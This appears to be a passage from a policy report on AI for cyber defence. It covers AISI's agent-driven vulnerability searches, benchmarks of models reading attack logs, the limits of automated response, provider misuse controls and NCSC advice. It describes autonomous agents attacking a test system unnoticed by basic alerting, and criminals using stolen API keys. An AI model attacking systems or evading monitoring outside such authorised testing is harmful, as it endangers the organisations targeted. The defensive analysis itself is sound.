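AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems before an attack, detect and investigate intrusions, and respond to them. The evidence is strongest for the first of these.

In its two-week search of its own cloud platform, AISI used a test copy with the same defences as the live system but no real data. It assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's work. The staff tried three methods: a model read the source code, an agent attacked the test system by itself, and a security researcher directed a model and approved each action.

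Both methods that attacked the running system found a serious flaw in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other users' data without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in usage fees, and fees for the whole project came to less than £1,000.

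The fees exclude staff time, which was the largest expense. Reading the source code was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of those flaws were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort the reports, and a company like Harbeck may have no such engineers. The method therefore took the most human effort, although it had seemed to need the least.

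AISI also found that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced monitoring system detected some of it, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials. Some agents evidently leave detectable traces, but a company needs suitable monitoring to find them.

Britain's government hackathons had similar results on a larger scale. GC3 reports that the teams spent £13,000 on model use in a month, or about £32 for each of the 407 weaknesses they found. They fixed all the critical ones and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Some of the findings were already known, and other protections covered them. The teams also found that the design of the system around the model mattered more than the choice of model. Agents reported possible flaws much faster than people could check them, so finding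 more flaws helps defenders only if they have enough staff to check and fix them.

Models have done much worse at detecting an intrusion in progress. In *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks*, Jacobs describes an April 2026 test in which the security company Simbian gave 11 models realistic Windows logs and asked them to find traces of an attack. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, finding on average 46 per cent of the evidence in each of MITRE's categories of attack method. Its scores ranged from 63 per cent for the preparation of an attacker's resources to 25 per cent for collection, the gathering of data before a theft. The low score for collection is a concern for organisations that face espionage.

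GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found only around 2 per cent, often because they treated the task as finished too early. Codex and CyAgent also stopped early in the university trial, so agents seem to do poorly at any search with no obvious end. Opus 4.6 found three times as much as Gemini 3 Flash but cost about 100 times as much per run, which is a serious drawback for a company that produces new logs every day.

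A defender need not find every trace, however. Suppose an intrusion leaves ten traces and a model has an independent 46 per cent chance of finding each one. It will find at least one with probability

1 − 0.54¹⁰ ≈ 0.998.

Even at 2 per cent for each trace, the chance would be about 18 per cent. Real misses probably cluster, which lowers the first figure, and the calculation ignores false alarms. One trace is only enough to start an investigation. Harbeck would need most of the others to remove the intruder and work out what was stolen.

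Simbian has an interest in these results, because it concluded that models need a harness that supplies knowledge about the organisation and guides the investigation, and it sells such products. The conclusion is still plausible, because GC3 and several research groups found that harnesses matter. The scores are probably out of date, because Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, and the models that have since finished it may well be better at reading logs too.

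Automatic response is the least developed of the three uses. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, explained in September why defenders cannot automate as freely as attackers. According to Martin, Chismon argued that an attacker gets a clear signal of success, such as an exploit that works, while a defender often cannot tell whether an action helped. An attacker may lose nothing from a failed attempt, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can stop the business. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

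Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* argues the opposite, that only a defence working at the attacker's speed can stop an AI attack. The company sells security AI, and its own research with Mayoral-Vilches weakens the claim, because the defending model that spotted the attacker fastest also locked itself out. Harbeck could sensibly let software disconnect one laptop at night, because someone can easily reconnect it in the morning. It should not let software shut off the connection to a water utility without a person's approval. Chismon's framework makes the same distinction, based on how far an action reaches, how predictable it is and whether someone can reverse it.

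### What AI companies can and cannot do

The companies that run the strongest models can watch for misuse, ban accounts, warn victims and governments, and restrict access to their most capable models. There is some evidence that restrictions help, since the groups behind the cyber operations Anthropic reported in September 2026 used only its weaker models. But those groups still did serious damage, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

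Attackers can get around these controls by using stolen accounts. In several break-ins, criminals stole API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a paid AI service. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. To the AI provider, such activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. Banning the account stops the attack but also cuts off the victim, who may be using the same key to run its business. Harbeck should therefore protect its AI keys as carefully as its passwords, and set a spending limit so that heavy use by a thief is noticed.

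People can run open-weight models without going through the provider. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these controls once it publishes a model's weights. If someone later discovers that the model is dangerous, the developer cannot recall the copies people have already made.

Restricting one company's model also does little to stop rivals from releasing similar ones. A commentary from the defence think tank RUSI argues that Claude Mythos belongs to a class of systems that will probably spread, and cites OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and a flaw-finding system from China's 360 Digital Security Group. Restrictions mainly give defenders time, perhaps the four to seven months by which open-weight models trailed in AISI's July tests. Defenders can fix a great many flaws in that time, but a water utility would need much longer to replace its pumps.

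The delay has a drawback for defenders, who may have to wait for a company to vet them. Most of them can probably manage without the strongest model. AISI found that every model in its cloud search turned up something worth fixing. NCSC New Zealand's *Cyber readiness in the frontier AI era* tells government bodies there that they do not need the most advanced models to stay protected, and directs them to existing security measures.

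### The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, after two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy range, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) sets out the advice. The agency thinks any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date, and expects similar abilities to reach open models during 2027. It recommends three priorities:

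1. Reduce what faces the internet. Many systems can move behind a corporate login or private connection. An organisation should watch the rest continuously and install fixes "within hours (rather than days)".
2. Take old systems offline. If nobody can scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, its owner should plan to replace or remove it, and until then assume that an intruder may already be inside.
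3. Strengthen everything else, with passkeys where possible and multi-factor authentication elsewhere, tested backups, practice at handling an incident, and no unsupported software.

The NCSC thinks it is possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that do not meet its basic standards. It also thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks. It warns against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

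The advice is sound, but Zero Energy supports only part of it. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the internet-facing systems, so the test is weak evidence for putting those systems first, as the NCSC does. Ordinary incidents are better evidence, since most begin with phishing or an exposed program. Zero Energy does support the warning about outdated risk analyses. The range had stronger controls than earlier ones, and the models got through by devising their own techniques, which a company could not have prevented just by installing the latest patches.

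### Large companies, small ones and old pumps

A large organisation usually has security staff and a way to test updates before everyone receives them, but it has difficulty keeping track of the systems it owns. The university network in Lin and colleagues' trial still had serious flaws despite monthly scans. A large organisation gains most from a complete list of its internet-facing systems, with a named owner for each. It can also make good use of AI searches because it has people to check the results, and it can afford a team to watch the network at night, when a three-hour intrusion might otherwise go unseen.

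Harbeck, with perhaps two people running its computers, cannot run such a team or test every fix. It will usually do better to let its software update automatically and accept an occasional failure. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the NCSC recommends automatic updates even for embedded devices, the small computers inside other equipment. Harbeck can also move its email and files to a large provider that installs fixes itself, though a stolen login would then give an attacker access to both.

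Small companies can get some help. A UK government letter to business leaders says that most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups. It mentions free cyber insurance for small organisations that obtain Cyber Essentials certification, and recommends a more demanding framework for large ones. *Cyber roundup*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, adds that approved advisers offer free consultations to small and medium-sized organisations. These measures should stop many criminals and make a state's work harder, but they will not keep out an intelligence service that is determined to get into Harbeck in particular and can wait for a mistake.

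The water utilities that buy Harbeck's pumps have a different problem, because their control units may be 20 years old, with no fixes available. Where a fix exists, installing it may mean stopping a pump, so the utility would be accepting a certain interruption to avoid a 2 per cent chance of one. Advice to patch within hours makes little sense for these utilities. Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, lists taking industrial systems off the internet as a continuing priority, and this is probably the most useful thing a utility can do.

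A utility could also keep Harbeck's maintenance connection closed except when an engineer needs it, record everything that passes through it, and practise running the pumps by hand. These measures make the old controller harder to reach and an attack on it less damaging, so it becomes a less useful target for a military planner who wants to stop the water in a crisis. Replacing the controller remains the only lasting solution, because the measures don't repair it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes the weaknesses that AI can now expose to years of "tech on the cheap".

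### New encryption standards

Defenders also have to replace some of their encryption, because future quantum computers could break some of the methods in use today. Post-quantum standards are designed to withstand such attacks. In a recent call to action that Whitehouse highlighted in September, CISA and the G7's cybersecurity working group urged organisations to prepare.

Defenders have a particular reason to adopt new encryption soon, because a state intelligence service can record Harbeck's encrypted traffic now and store it until the service is able to decrypt it. A customer's order for spare parts will be worthless by then, but a pump design that stays in service for 20 years may still be valuable. Harbeck will receive most of the new encryption through ordinary software updates. The utilities will find the change harder, since an old controller may lack the memory or processing power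 for the new methods, and they may have to protect the controller's connection instead.

New encryption would not have stopped most of the intrusions described so far, because the attackers used stolen passwords or exploited unpatched software. A company with two IT staff should therefore not let the switch to new encryption delay urgent fixes. It can start the switch by asking suppliers when they will support the new standards, and by refusing to buy equipment that will never support them.
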